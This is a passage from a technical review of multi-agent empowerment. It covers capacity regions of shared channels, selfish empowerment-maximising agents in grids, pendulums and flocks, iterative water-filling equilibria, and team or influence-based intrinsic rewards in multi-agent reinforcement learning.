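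Seshadri and colleagues use a similar channel to prove that the gap has no upper limit. Each agent sends a number and a guess at the other agent's number. If both guesses are right, the outcome is the correct pair of numbers. Otherwise it is a random pair. They conclude that the total capacity falls to zero as the range of numbers grows. This seems too low, because agents who restrict themselves to two pairs still transmit close to 1.5 bits. But the joint capacity still grows without limit.

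### The capacity region and three classes of channel

Total capacity does not say how the agents can divide the channel between them. The capacity region does. It contains every pair of rates at which A and B can send separate messages over many uses of the channel. If x is A's rate and y is B's, then for given independent action probabilities the limits are

x ≤ I(A;R|B), y ≤ I(B;R|A), and x + y ≤ I(A,B;R).

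The full region also includes averages of pairs that different probabilities allow, because the agents can switch between plans.

For the counter, each agent can send at most 1 bit per use, and the pair can send at most 1.5. Agent A can send a full bit while B sends half a bit. When A chooses its presses by coin flip, the display reveals B's action only when it shows 0 or 2, which is half the time. B must repeat itself enough to make up for the losses, which leaves half a bit per use. Once an observer has worked out B's message, it knows all of B's presses and can subtract them from the displays to recover A's.

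This calculation assumes that the observer can use one agent's message to read the other's. Capdepuy and colleagues also define a region for agents that know only the shared signal, C. All three limits of this region are calculated given C, which replaces the other agent's action in the first two. A signal can enlarge this region even when it adds nothing to the total, because it can help each agent predict the other. Capdepuy and colleagues use the capacities and this region to sort channels into three classes.

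In a **non-interfering** channel, each agent controls a separate part of the outcome. If two agents each have a switch for a different lamp, each can send 1 bit whatever the other does. Joint and total capacity are both 2 bits, and correlating the actions can only reduce the information sent.

**Weakly interfering** channels also have equal joint and total capacities, but a shared signal helps the agents divide that capacity. The staircase lamp, which changes when exactly one of two people flips a switch, has joint and total capacities of 1 bit. If neither agent knows what the other is doing, the best equal split is only about 0.21 bits each, because each agent's flips disturb the other's. With a signal that assigns turns, one agent can leave its switch alone while the other sends a full bit, so each averages 0.5 bits. The two-key lock is also weakly interfering.

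**Strongly interfering** channels have a joint capacity higher than their total capacity. The counter and the red and green light are examples. Coordination increases the group's overall influence only in this class.

### Two agents on a line

Capdepuy and colleagues apply these classes to the earlier example of two agents on a line of cells. They vary the distance between the agents and whether each can stay in place as well as step left or right. If both agents step toward the same empty cell, one chosen at random moves there and the other stays put. The table gives the capacities in bits.

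| Starting position | Left or right only: total | Left or right only: joint | With "stay": total | With "stay": joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One empty cell between them | 2 | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty cells between them | 2 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Without the "stay" action, coordination adds nothing to the group's capacity, however far apart the agents are. This holds even when there is one cell between the agents and both try to step into it. Their final positions are then random, but neither of the two possible arrangements can result from any other pair of moves, so an observer can still tell which moves both agents chose.

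When the agents are touching and can also choose to "stay", four of the nine pairs of moves leave them where they were: both stay, both push against each other, or either one pushes while the other stays. The other five pairs each have a distinct result, so there are six possible arrangements. Coordinated agents can make all six equally likely, which gives a capacity of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

The capacities here are exactly 1 bit higher than those of the counter because the two problems have the same structure. An observer can always tell which agents stepped away from their neighbour. If exactly one did, the observer can also tell whether the other followed it or stayed, which adds another bit. If both stepped away or neither did, the observer learns nothing more. The agents therefore benefit from having exactly one of them step away more often than chance would allow. They do this two-thirds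 of the time in the best coordinated plan and half the time in the best independent one. The gain is again 0.085 bits from 0.082 bits of coordination.

With one empty cell between them, the agents lose information only when both step into it, because the result looks the same as if one had stepped in and the other had stayed. A coordinated pair never makes that combination of moves and can choose the other eight equally often, which gives 3 bits. Independent agents can rule it out only if one of them never steps inward. Their best plan is to step inward less often and accept an occasional clash, which gives 2.92 bits.

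When the agents are two cells apart, they no longer interfere with each other, and all nine pairs of moves lead to different arrangements. The capacity is therefore log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, with or without coordination.

Coordination adds little on the line, about 3% of capacity. The extra action adds far more, raising total capacity by at least half a bit at every distance. When agents are close together, the extra action also changes the channel from a class where coordination is useless to one where it helps.

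### When a little cooperation brings a large gain

Communication engineers have measured coordination by counting the bits that senders exchange before they transmit. If two senders communicate directly, their total capacity rises by at most the number of bits they exchange. *On the power of cooperation* (Noorzad, Effros and colleagues, 2014) shows that the gain can be far larger if the senders cooperate through a third party. This "cooperation facilitator" sees both senders' messages and gives each sender a small amount of information.

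Their example is a channel in which each agent has 2ᵐ actions. We can picture it as a huge table with a row for each of A's actions and a column for each of B's, where every cell is either good or bad. In a good cell, the outcome reveals both actions exactly. In a bad cell, it shows only an error mark. The table has two properties:

- Any large block of rows and columns consists almost entirely of bad cells, so independent agents who use many actions usually get an error.
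- If we divide any row into consecutive runs of equal length, every run contains at least one good cell, and the same holds for columns. The length of a run has to grow faster than m, but only slightly. One choice is m × log₂ m cells, which is about 10,000 when m is 1,000.

*On the Power of Cooperation* proves that such tables exist by filling in the cells at random, making most of them bad. When m is large, almost every table made this way has both properties.

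With a facilitator, A's message determines a row and B's message determines a run of columns. The facilitator knows both messages, so it can find a good cell in that row and run, then tell B which column to use in a little more than log₂ m bits. The outcome reveals both messages without error, so the pair transmits nearly 2m bits in a single step. Without the facilitator, the pair can transmit at most about 1.24m bits when m is large. The gain is at least about 0.76m bits, minus the number of advice bits. At m = 1,000, this formula gives a gain of about 750 bits with about 13 bits of advice, although the theorem guarantees it only for sufficiently large m.

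A gain of this size needs an enormous number of actions. In a channel of fixed size, advice can't raise the capacity above the joint capacity, so for the counter it can add at most 0.085 bits. But Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, prove that for a class of channels the gain per bit of advice grows without limit as the advice shrinks to zero. The counter is in this class, as the table of matching probabilities would suggest. A channel in which two radio signals add together with random noise is also in the class, and its gain is at least proportional to the square root of the advice when the advice is small.

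We use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each action pair's outcomes differ from the average outcomes under the best independent plan. A channel belongs to this class if the agents can raise the average divergence by correlating their actions, using only action pairs that the independent plan also uses. For the counter, the divergence is 2 bits for a display of 0 or 2 and 1 bit for a display of 1. Matching more often raises the average from 1.5 to 1.67 bits. For two separate lamps, the divergence is 2 bits for every outcome, so correlation can't improve on the independent plan.

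These results are consistent with the proof that a shared signal doesn't increase how much the agents themselves can send. A die is unrelated to the agents' messages, so what the outcome reveals about the die is not information about those messages. The facilitator's advice, however, depends on the messages, and the agents can use the whole gain to send them.

The effect of a very small amount of advice depends on how reliable the communication has to be. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2018) prove in *Can Negligible Cooperation Increase Capacity?* that the gain in capacity shrinks smoothly to zero as the amount of advice does, if errors only have to be rare on average over all messages. If errors have to be rare for every pair of messages, the capacity can jump. *Every Bit Counts* (2021) notes that a fixed number of bits can then be enough to change the capacity region, however long the transmission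 is.

The facilitator also has to be well informed. *Negligible Cooperation* (2019) shows that for two senders, when errors have to be rare on average, the gain is at most twice the rate at which each sender reports to the facilitator. If the facilitator only passes on part of what it receives, the gain is also at most twice the rate at which it sends advice to each of them. To gain more than that from a little advice, the facilitator has to combine what it knows about both agents and work out which actions fit together.

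## What happens when each agent maximises its own empowerment

Capacities describe what a group could do, so to predict what it will do we also need a rule for choosing actions. Under the simplest selfish rule, each agent moves at every step toward the state where its own individual empowerment is highest. The agents have no task and, unlike a team that maximises one joint score, no reason to help each other. Any pattern in the group comes from how their actions affect one another.

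### Three experiments on a grid

Capdepuy and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2007. In one, two agents move on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that steps off the right side reappears on the left. Each agent has a rigid body that covers one or more cells, and a move fails if it would make the bodies overlap. Each agent senses its own position and between zero and six bits of the other's position, through a noisy sensor.

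Empowerment rose only when the agents could both collide with and sense each other. When they could collide, having more information about the other's position increased empowerment. Larger bodies also increased it up to a point, after which the agents blocked each other too often.

The gains were tiny, below 0.016 bits, and they arise only because the agents in this calculation, unusually, choose their moves without knowing where they start. Like the lost agent on an infinite grid, they can't tell from their own position which way they stepped, but a neighbour can serve as a landmark if they can see it. After a step to the right, an agent is more likely than usual to find its neighbour directly on its right, because it has either walked up to the neighbour or bumped into it. An agent that knew its starting cell and had a reliable sensor would have 2 bits of empowerment when alone, and a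 neighbour could only lower that.

In the second experiment, up to about 100 single-cell agents moved at random, and each sensed only how crowded it was on four sides. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density. In a nearly empty world an agent's readings hardly change whatever it does, and in a packed one it can't move. When the agents could adapt their choices to their current reading, the best density also depended on the sensor's range. Capdepuy and colleagues compare this to an animal's ecological niche. But the sensors detected only other agents, so a solitary agent had zero empowerment by design, and the experiment could not have shown solitude to be best.

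The agents act on their scores only in the third experiment. A thousand of them share a 100 × 100 grid whose edges wrap around, and each counts the agents in the 7 × 7 square around it, about five on average. At first they move at random. After every million moves, the simulation uses all the data so far to recalculate the empowerment associated with each count, and the agents then move toward the counts with the highest empowerment.

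The crowd formed dense clusters with rings of agents around them, clusters with regular rows of holes, and clusters that alternated between high and low density. Empowerment sometimes climbed quickly as a structure formed. Capdepuy and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which the agents' behaviour builds a structure that makes the same behaviour more empowering. None of the structures lasted, because the recalculated scores eventually led to a new rule. Even at its height, empowerment was less than 0.01 bits, so the agents gained very little control over what they sensed.

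### Treating other agents' actions as noise

The grid experiments estimate empowerment by collecting statistics on what follows each action, which is impractical for bodies that move continuously. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin calculate it from the equations of motion instead. They extend a single-agent method from Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. The calculation has five steps:

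1. Predict how the whole system would move if no agent acted. Then work out how far a small push by each agent, at each moment, would shift each agent's state at the end of the horizon. This is linearisation: it assumes that doubling a push doubles its effect.
2. For each agent, treat the effects of everyone else's pushes as noise in its sensor.
3. Find the random pushes that would carry the most information from the agent to its own sensor through that noise, within a limit on their total power.
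4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every agent in turn until nobody's pushes change.
5. Have each agent take the real action that most increases its empowerment at the next moment.

Steps 2 to 4 use hypothetical pushes to measure what an agent could do from its current state. Nothing actually moves except in step 5.

For agent n, the noise from step 2 is

Zₙ = Rₙ + Σ Cₙ Fₙₘ Sₘ Fₙₘᵀ Cₙᵀ, summed over every other agent m,

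and its empowerment is

Eₙ = ½ log₂ ( |Cₙ Fₙₙ Sₙ Fₙₙᵀ Cₙᵀ + Zₙ| / |Zₙ| ).

The symbols are as follows:

- Zₙ is the covariance matrix of all the noise in agent n's sensor. A covariance matrix records how much each of several quantities varies and how they vary together.
- Rₙ is the part of that noise that comes from the sensor itself.
- Cₙ is the sensor, which picks out the parts of agent n's state that count.
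- Fₙₘ is the sensitivity of agent n's final state to agent m's actions over the horizon. Fₙₙ is its sensitivity to its own actions.
- Sₘ is the covariance matrix of agent m's hypothetical pushes. The sum of its diagonal entries, which is the total power, can't exceed a budget Pₘ.
- ᵀ turns a matrix on its side, so that its rows become columns.
- |·| is the determinant, which here measures the volume over which the readings spread.

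The second formula therefore compares how widely the readings spread when agent n acts with how widely noise alone would spread them. If the sensor reports a single number, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise), where "signal" and "noise" are variances. A signal three times as strong as the noise gives 1 bit. If a neighbour's actions then double the noise, the agent's empowerment falls to 0.66 bits. (The original formulas use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

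Each agent has its own sensor to influence, so this is an interference channel. Engineers often treat interference as noise for practical reasons. Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa (2008), in *Competitive Design of Multiuser MIMO Systems based on Game Theory*, do so because it lets each radio link operate without coordinating with the rest. But this can understate what an agent could achieve. A receiver that can decode a very strong interfering signal can subtract it, so the interference no longer reduces its capacity. An agent that could work out what its neighbours had just done might also subtract their effects, but empowerment calculated with interference as noise would not reflect that.

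### Water-filling and the equilibrium

Step 3 has a well-known solution called water-filling. An agent may be able to influence its readings in several independent ways, called modes, some noisier than others. We can picture the modes as sections of a tank whose floor is higher where the noise is greater. The agent's power is like water poured into the tank. It settles at one level, so the quietest modes get the most power and the noisiest may get none.

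For example, suppose an agent has 4 units of power and two modes with noise levels of 1 and 3. The water level is 4, so the agent puts 3 units into the quiet mode and 1 into the noisy one. This gives it an empowerment of 1.21 bits, compared with 1.16 if it split the power evenly. With only 1 unit of power, it would use the quiet mode alone.

With several agents, each agent's power interferes with the others. When one agent changes how it allocates its power, the others have to recalculate their own allocations, which is why step 4 repeats the calculation. This procedure is called iterative water-filling. If the allocations stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) explains that the procedure converges to a unique equilibrium if the interference is weak enough, but may cycle or diverge if the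 interference is strong.

Two radio links that share two frequency bands show both cases. Each link has 10 units of power, and the background noise in each band is 1. Suppose first that each link receives the other's signal at half strength. If one link splits its power unevenly between the bands, the other's best reply is to put more power into the opposite band, but with only half the difference between bands. The difference shrinks with every reply until both links divide their power equally.

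Now suppose each link receives the other's signal at double strength. If both start in the first band and reply at the same moment, both move to the second, then both move back, and so on forever. If they take turns, the second link moves to the empty band and the first stays where it is, so the selfish links divide the bands without any agreement.

Even when the procedure settles, the result may be bad for everyone. At half-strength interference, each link transmits 1.28 bits in equilibrium. If each kept to its own band, both would transmit 1.73 bits. But a link that then put a quarter of its power into the other's band would transmit 1.79 bits and cut the other to 1.22. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting but both lose when both defect. Leshem and Zehavi (2007) show in *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel* that such dilemmas occur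 in interference channels, and propose that the links bargain over the bands instead. The formulas for multi-agent empowerment are the same, so selfish agents can also reach an equilibrium in which all of them have less empowerment than they could have.

This strategic behaviour can't arise in the two systems on which Shah and colleagues tested their method, because each agent's sensor reads a single angle, so the agent has only one mode. Its best plan is always to put all its power into that mode. Other agents' noise lowers its score but doesn't change its plan, so the calculation settles after one round. The agents' interactions in these experiments therefore come from step 5, as they move and change each other's surroundings.

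### Two linked pendulums

A pendulum has the most empowerment when it stands upright. If a free pendulum one metre long leans one degree from upright, the linear approximation predicts a lean of about 29 degrees after 1.3 seconds. A pendulum that starts at rest one degree from hanging straight down never swings further than one degree. Small pushes therefore make far more difference at the top, although the approximation is also least reliable there because it is inaccurate for large leans.

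Tiomkin and colleagues showed that a single pendulum can find this position without being given it as a goal. Its motor was too weak to lift it directly, so it followed increases in empowerment, swinging back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the top. It got there after 10 to 13 seconds and stayed balanced.

Shah and colleagues joined two such pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent turned only its own hinge, sensed only its own angle and had a horizon of 1.3 seconds. They varied the maximum torque (turning force) of each hinge and counted a pendulum as "up" if it was within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical.

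When one agent was much stronger, it usually rose and stayed up, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could rise together. Neither rose with a torque below about 0.5 in the simulation's units. Each pendulum had high empowerment when both were up, but generally less than when one dominated.

Shah and colleagues describe the shared rise in empowerment as cooperation, but only the result is cooperative, because neither agent takes the other's empowerment into account. The same rule leads a stronger agent to keep its neighbour's empowerment low. The outcome depends only on how evenly matched the agents are.

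In another set of runs, the right-hand agent chose its actions to maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment, while the left-hand agent still maximised its own. The left pendulum then rose in many cases where it had been too weak to rise by itself, and it needed less torque when its helper was stronger. The helper doesn't need to be told that the left pendulum should be upright, because the left agent's empowerment is highest in that position. Whether empowerment matches what a person would want is a harder question, and it also arises with other altruistic objectives.

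### A flock that splits into two streams

The second system is a flock of 125 agents based on a model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues. The agents move at constant speed on a plane whose edges wrap around, and each tends to turn toward the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each agent steer, and its sensor measures only its own heading.

The flock's order parameter measures how well the agents are aligned. It is the length of the average of their directions, with each direction drawn as an arrow of length 1. It is 1 if all agents move the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out.

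Without steering, the flock quickly settled on a shared heading. Its order parameter approached 1, and average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent steered to maximise its own empowerment, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment stayed much higher. Starting from random headings, the agents still grouped together, first into thin strands and then into a band across the plane, with two streams moving in opposite directions. Neighbours within a stream were probably well aligned, but the streams' opposite headings cancelled out in the order parameter.

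The pendulums suggest why this happens. Neighbours who share an agent's heading pull it back whenever it turns, much as gravity pulls back a hanging pendulum. Neighbours heading the opposite way pull it further round once it starts to turn, so an agent among them is like an upright pendulum, and a small steering action can change its heading a great deal. An agent with neighbours of both kinds is in between, because their pulls partly cancel.

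This explanation also fits the altruistic runs. In a flock of 100, every agent acted to maximise the empowerment of one agent, the "leader". The leader's empowerment rose, and the other 99 aligned with each other while the leader moved against them. By aligning, the 99 gave up much of their control over their own headings to give the leader as much control as possible. The word "leader" is misleading, since no agent followed it. Its empowerment was its ability to change its own heading, and its sensor did not cover the flock's heading.

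The simulation needs less computation than one might expect from the number of agents, because agents affect each other strongly only when they are close. Between one distance band and the next, the average influence fell by a factor of about 700, and beyond that by much more. The calculation could therefore skip most pairs, which would make larger flocks practical.

### Why a similar drive can produce an aligned flock

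Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, found nearly the opposite result using a closely related drive, which they call future state maximisation. Their agents are discs on an endless plane. At each step, an agent can go straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It sees through a ring of 40 sensors, each of which registers whether other agents fill more than half of its part of the horizon.

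For each possible move, an agent looks four steps ahead and counts the different views it could have along the way. It then picks the move with the highest count. Each move can lead to at most 156 views, one for each position the agent could reach (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 over the four steps). The agent assumes that everyone else will keep moving in a straight line, and it ignores any future that follows a collision. This resembles the shortcut for empowerment in predictable worlds, except that the shortcut counts only readings at the end of the horizon.

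Groups of 50 agents formed a compact flock with an order parameter of about 0.98, similar to that of starlings. Collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than without the drive. The rule includes no instruction to stay together, align or avoid collisions. The table compares this flock with the one that split.

| | Charlesworth and Turner | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent senses | Where other agents block its view | Its own heading |
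| Physical effect of neighbours | None | They pull its heading toward theirs |
| Assumption about the others | They continue in a straight line | Their actions are random noise |
| What an agent maximises | Number of different views within four steps | Information its actions can carry to its later heading |
| Result | One aligned flock, order about 0.98 | Two opposing streams, order near 0 |

Much of the difference comes from what the agents sense. An agent that senses only other agents sees nothing when it is alone, so all its possible futures look the same. It has to stay near others, which means travelling in the same direction, because agents that head in different directions are soon too far apart to see each other in detail. Within an aligned group, a small change of speed or direction changes an agent's whole view. Charlesworth and Turner point out that the rule rewards variety in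 the views an agent could have later, regardless of how varied the flock is now. An agent that senses its own heading, by contrast, can control what it senses without any neighbours, and neighbours that also maximise their own empowerment make its heading harder to control.

Shah and colleagues also emphasise the sensors, but the two models differ in every row of the table, including whether neighbours physically constrain an agent. To find out how much the sensor matters by itself, someone would have to give the Vicsek agents a visual sensor and change nothing else.

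The group breaks up into smaller flocks if the agents start too far apart or facing too many directions, because they can't find a route to the aligned state within four steps. It also breaks up if agents assume that the others will be much less orderly than they are.

*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023) replaces the count of views with their entropy, which also reflects how often each view occurs. Depending on the agents' speed and turning ability, the same drive produces aligned flocks like those of birds, disordered swarms or rotating groups. Turner also varied how unpredictable the agents assume their neighbours to be. Alignment was best when they expected random turns of about 5 to 7 degrees per step, close to how much the agents actually varied. Forecasting the neighbours well made the flock slightly more orderly, even though each agent used the forecast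 only to keep its own options open.

### Whether selfish agents end up cooperating

Tiomkin and colleagues described it as an open question whether agents that empower themselves will cooperate or come into conflict. Later evidence includes examples of both. Pendulums rise together only when they are evenly matched. Radio links divide the bands between them when interference is strong, but waste them when it is moderate. In each case the outcome depends on how the agents' actions affect one another, so knowing that each agent maximises its own empowerment isn't enough to predict it.

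An agent's expectations about the others also affect its behaviour, especially when they compete for something scarce. In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, Guckelsberger and Polani (2014) simulated agents that share a limited resource they need to survive. The agents take turns, and each maximises its own empowerment using a guess about what the others will do to the resource before its next turn. Each agent slowly corrects its guess when it turns out to be wrong. Different initial guesses made the agents greedy, sparing or a mixture of the two. Agents in these simulations show restraint to keep control of their own futures, and they may stop if they expect the others to behave differently.

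*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the presence of other agents could also correct a weakness of empowerment in single agents. A lone agent may fixate on an object that is easy to control and has many settings. Other agents could disturb the object or compete for it, which would force the first agent to look elsewhere. But the agents might instead tacitly agree to keep separate objects, and each would then stay fixated on its own.

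We can't learn much about lasting cooperation from the method used for the pendulums and the flock. Each agent seeks only to increase its empowerment at the next moment and assumes that the others do nothing meanwhile. It doesn't remember how the others have behaved, so it can't return a favour, punish a defector or accept a loss now in exchange for help later. Much of human cooperation relies on these abilities. The method also measures an agent's empowerment by the effects of small pushes, and an agent strong enough to force its way to any state might rank its options differently.

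Methods for single agents have recently moved well beyond such simple worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent in Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers. The method first learns a varied set of skills, then estimates the agent's empowerment in a state by how many skills it can carry out from there with distinguishable results. A second policy directs the agent toward states with high estimates. With empowerment defined over the contents of its inventory, the agent learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. However, there were no other agents like it in the game. Several such agents in a world like this would have things to trade, steal and build together, unlike pendulums or agents that can only steer.

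## Rewarding a team for joint empowerment or mutual influence

Agents that maximise their own empowerment cooperate only when it benefits each of them. To get more cooperation, a designer can score the whole team as one agent. Each member still chooses its own actions, but with the aim of raising the team's joint empowerment. In a predictable world, joint empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the team can bring about together, so a teammate's options count as much as the agent's own.

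### Ultimate Frisbee without goals

Clements and Polani built their simplified Frisbee game to see how a team would play with this score and no other motive. In the real sport, teams pass a flying disc up the field and score by catching it in the opposing end zone. The simulation has no end zones or goals, only open play on the 20 × 20 grid. The main rules are:

- A player can stay put or step to one of the four adjacent squares, unless another player is there.
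- A player can pick up the disc from its own square, or catch it if its path crosses that square.
- A player holding the disc can't move, but can throw it to any other square within a maximum distance.
- After a throw, the thrower can't take the disc again until someone else has thrown it.

On its turn, a player goes through the sequences of actions its team could take over the next few steps. It then takes the action that lets the team reach the most end states.

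In the open field, a player can reach 25 squares in three steps, which is worth log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. If the maximum throwing distance is large, a player with the disc can throw it to any of the other 399 squares, which is worth 8.64 bits. Suppose the disc is one square away and the player looks three steps ahead. If the player first steps onto the disc's square, it has just enough time to pick up the disc and throw it. If it does anything else first, it has no time to throw and loses those 399 end states, so it goes to the disc.

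Four familiar tactics emerged. Players moved away from the edges of the field and from each other, where they could reach more squares. They also went straight to a loose disc, intercepted opponents' throws, and passed to their teammates.

Of the four, only passing depends on scoring the team, because the others also increase a player's own options. A player that throws the disc gives up its chance to throw, and within a short lookahead it can't get that chance back. The team score also counts the throws a teammate could make after catching the disc, so the best throw is one that a teammate can catch. The teammate makes the catch because it uses the same score.

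Clements and Polani anticipate the objection that the rules build these tactics in, and they agree that their settings favour catching and throwing, since a player has far more possible throws than moves. If a throw could reach only the four adjacent squares, it would be worth 2 bits instead of 8.64, and the disc would attract players much less. The ban on retaking the disc also makes a teammate's catch more valuable.

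They reply that they intended this dependence. Empowerment is supposed to produce behaviour from the way agents and their environment interact, just as an agent is drawn to a pushable box merely because it can move the box. They suggest that the goals people write for a task may often restate what the environment already encourages. A team could first learn habits from empowerment, then refine them by training on a real goal.

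This is a good defence of the measure, but the defence works best for games where having options helps a team win. In hot potato, where whoever is left holding the object loses, players maximising the same measure would chase the object, unless losing also reduced their options within their lookahead. The simulation can't show whether the Frisbee tactics win matches, because players can't score in it.

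### Rewarding influence over a partner

Another way to encourage teamwork is to reward agents for affecting one another. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add an influence reward to each agent's ordinary task reward. To calculate agent k's influence on a partner j, they take three steps:

1. Predict the probabilities of j's possible actions, given what k actually did.
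2. Predict them again for each action k might have taken, and average the results according to how likely k was to take each one.
3. Reward k with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions.

The reward is zero if j would have behaved the same way whatever k did. On average, it equals I(Aₖ;Aⱼ|s), the mutual information between the two agents' actions in state s, so it directly encourages coordination.

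The tests used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents gather apples and the whole group does badly if everyone acts selfishly. Groups with the influence reward collected more in both games than groups with standard training, which learned almost nothing in Harvest. In one run of Cleanup, an influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A partner that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view. The partner then changed its plans, which earned the influencer the influence reward.

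In a second experiment, agents could send each other symbols, and they learned what to send from the influence reward. Across 100 training runs with different settings, the agents most influenced by messages tended to get more reward themselves. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful to the agents receiving them. The correlation is suggestive, but influence and reward could also both have been higher in runs where the agents learned well for other reasons.

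### Influence exerted and influence available

van der Heiden and colleagues wanted to correct a different fault. Agents that train together can learn to rely on their partners' habits without watching what the partners do, and they then fail when a partner changes. To make agents more responsive, van der Heiden and colleagues add an empowerment term to the task reward. One version uses transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another's later behaviour:

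E(k→j) = max over ω of I(Aₖ at time t; Aⱼ at time t+1 | s),

where ω is a hypothetical policy for agent k. An earlier version by Salge and Polani measured k's influence on j's sensor readings. Measuring j's next action instead captures only the influence that passes through j's own decisions.

The social influence reward measures the influence an agent exerts under its actual policy, while transfer empowerment measures the influence it could exert. Suppose a speaker can tell an obedient listener to go left or right. Transfer empowerment is 1 bit, however often the speaker uses each command. But if left is always correct and the speaker always says "left", the speaker exerts no influence in the information-theoretic sense, because its command never varies.

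If the speaker says "left" nine times in ten, the average influence reward is 0.47 bits, but each "left" earns only 0.15 bits and each "right" earns 3.32. This gives the speaker a reason to give the wrong command occasionally. The task reward may outweigh that incentive, but the two rewards conflict. With transfer empowerment, a pair can settle on the best behaviour and still score highly, provided that the listener would respond if the speaker did something else.

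The other version of the reward uses joint empowerment, which needs one calculation for the whole team, while transfer empowerment needs one for each ordered pair of agents, or 90 for a team of ten. Van der Heiden and colleagues therefore propose joint empowerment as a substitute that takes less computation, although it measures something different. Two agents that each control a separate lamp have 2 bits of joint empowerment even if they ignore each other.

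Joint rewards can still be hard to estimate reliably for large teams because, as *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) points out, the number of joint observations grows combinatorially with the number of agents. But agents rewarded separately for exploring often explore the same things. The paper proposes rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution to what the team explores together.

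### Estimating empowerment with a guessing network

The tasks of van der Heiden and colleagues have continuous states and actions, so nobody can list every outcome. They use a variational lower bound, which replaces an unknown probability with a neural network's guess. For joint empowerment, the quantity to estimate is I(A;S′), where A is the team's joint action and S′ is the next state. It depends on the probability of each action given the result, which is unknown. A network q(a|s′) looks at the result and guesses which action caused it. Then

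I(A;S′) ≥ average of [log q(a|s′) − log ω(a)],

where ω(a) is the probability of trying action a. (Everything here is also conditional on the current state.) The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the guesser's. It is never negative, so a bad guesser can only make the bound too low.

In the button and lamp example from the beginning, the lamp matches the button nine times in ten and carries 0.53 bits about it. A guesser that assigns the matching button a probability of 0.9 gives a bound equal to this value. An overconfident guesser that assigns 0.99 gives a bound of 0.32 bits, and one that always assigns 0.5 gives a bound of zero.

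Training improves the guesser and adjusts ω so that the team tries actions whose results are easier to tell apart. This moves the estimate toward the capacity. A third network predicts the next state, so the method can evaluate actions without carrying them out.

For transfer empowerment, the guesser predicts the first agent's action from the partner's reaction, but in the published formula it also receives the state to which the partner is reacting. If that state already reveals the first agent's action, for example because it contains the agent's message, the guesser can succeed even if the partner ignores the message. The estimate may then include the first agent's influence on the world as well as on the partner.

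### Results on three cooperative tasks

In the first task, a speaker sends symbols to guide a listener to one of several landmarks. The easy version has three landmarks and three symbols. The hard version has six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles that the speaker alone can see. In the second task, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and they can't agree in advance who goes where. The third task has three simulated cars on roads with junctions or obstacles.

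The table compares the rewards with MADDPG, a standard method that trains each agent using every agent's observations. All figures are percentages, and a dash means no result.

| Task and measure | MADDPG | Social influence | Transfer empowerment | Joint empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy guidance: reached target | 92.0 | 88.0 | 91.1 | – |
| Hard guidance: reached target | 40.5 | 31.5 | 61.1 | – |
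| Hard guidance: hit an obstacle | 49.4 | 51.2 | 31.1 | – |
| Landmarks: success | 80.5 | 61.9 | 89.9 | 95.9 |
| Landmarks: collisions | 53.3 | 70.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
| Cars at junctions: collisions | 12.7 | – | – | 5.6 |
| Cars with obstacles: collisions | 31.9 | – | – | 12.4 |

Transfer empowerment made no real difference when each landmark could have its own symbol. It helped in the hard version, where the speaker had to send something closer to directions and the listener had to keep attending to the speaker. The social influence reward did worse than MADDPG on every measure in these tests, as one might expect if that reward competes with the task.

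The large drop in collisions under joint empowerment may simply be due to agents keeping apart, rather than responding to one another. Agents have less room to manoeuvre when they are close together, so the score rewards distance, just as it led the Frisbee players to find space. van der Heiden and colleagues left cooperation with unfamiliar partners to future work. Their results show better teamwork among agents that trained together, which is weaker evidence than a direct test that the agents could cope with a new partner.

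### Influence rewards since 2025

Newer methods reward influence over more specific targets. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) uses a task with two agents and two boxes. A box barely moves unless both agents push it, and the agents get no reward until one box reaches a wall. Ordinary exploration fails because the agents rarely push the same box long enough to learn what happens.

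The method measures how much each part of the world changes because of the agents' chosen actions, compared with random ones. It gives extra reward for influence on parts that the agents have recently been changing together, and on parts that rarely change. The agents then concentrate on one box. Of the methods tested, only this one solved the task, and it failed if either extra reward was removed. Two agents that could move a box together already have the joint empowerment to do so, but they may never discover this unless something rewards them for trying.

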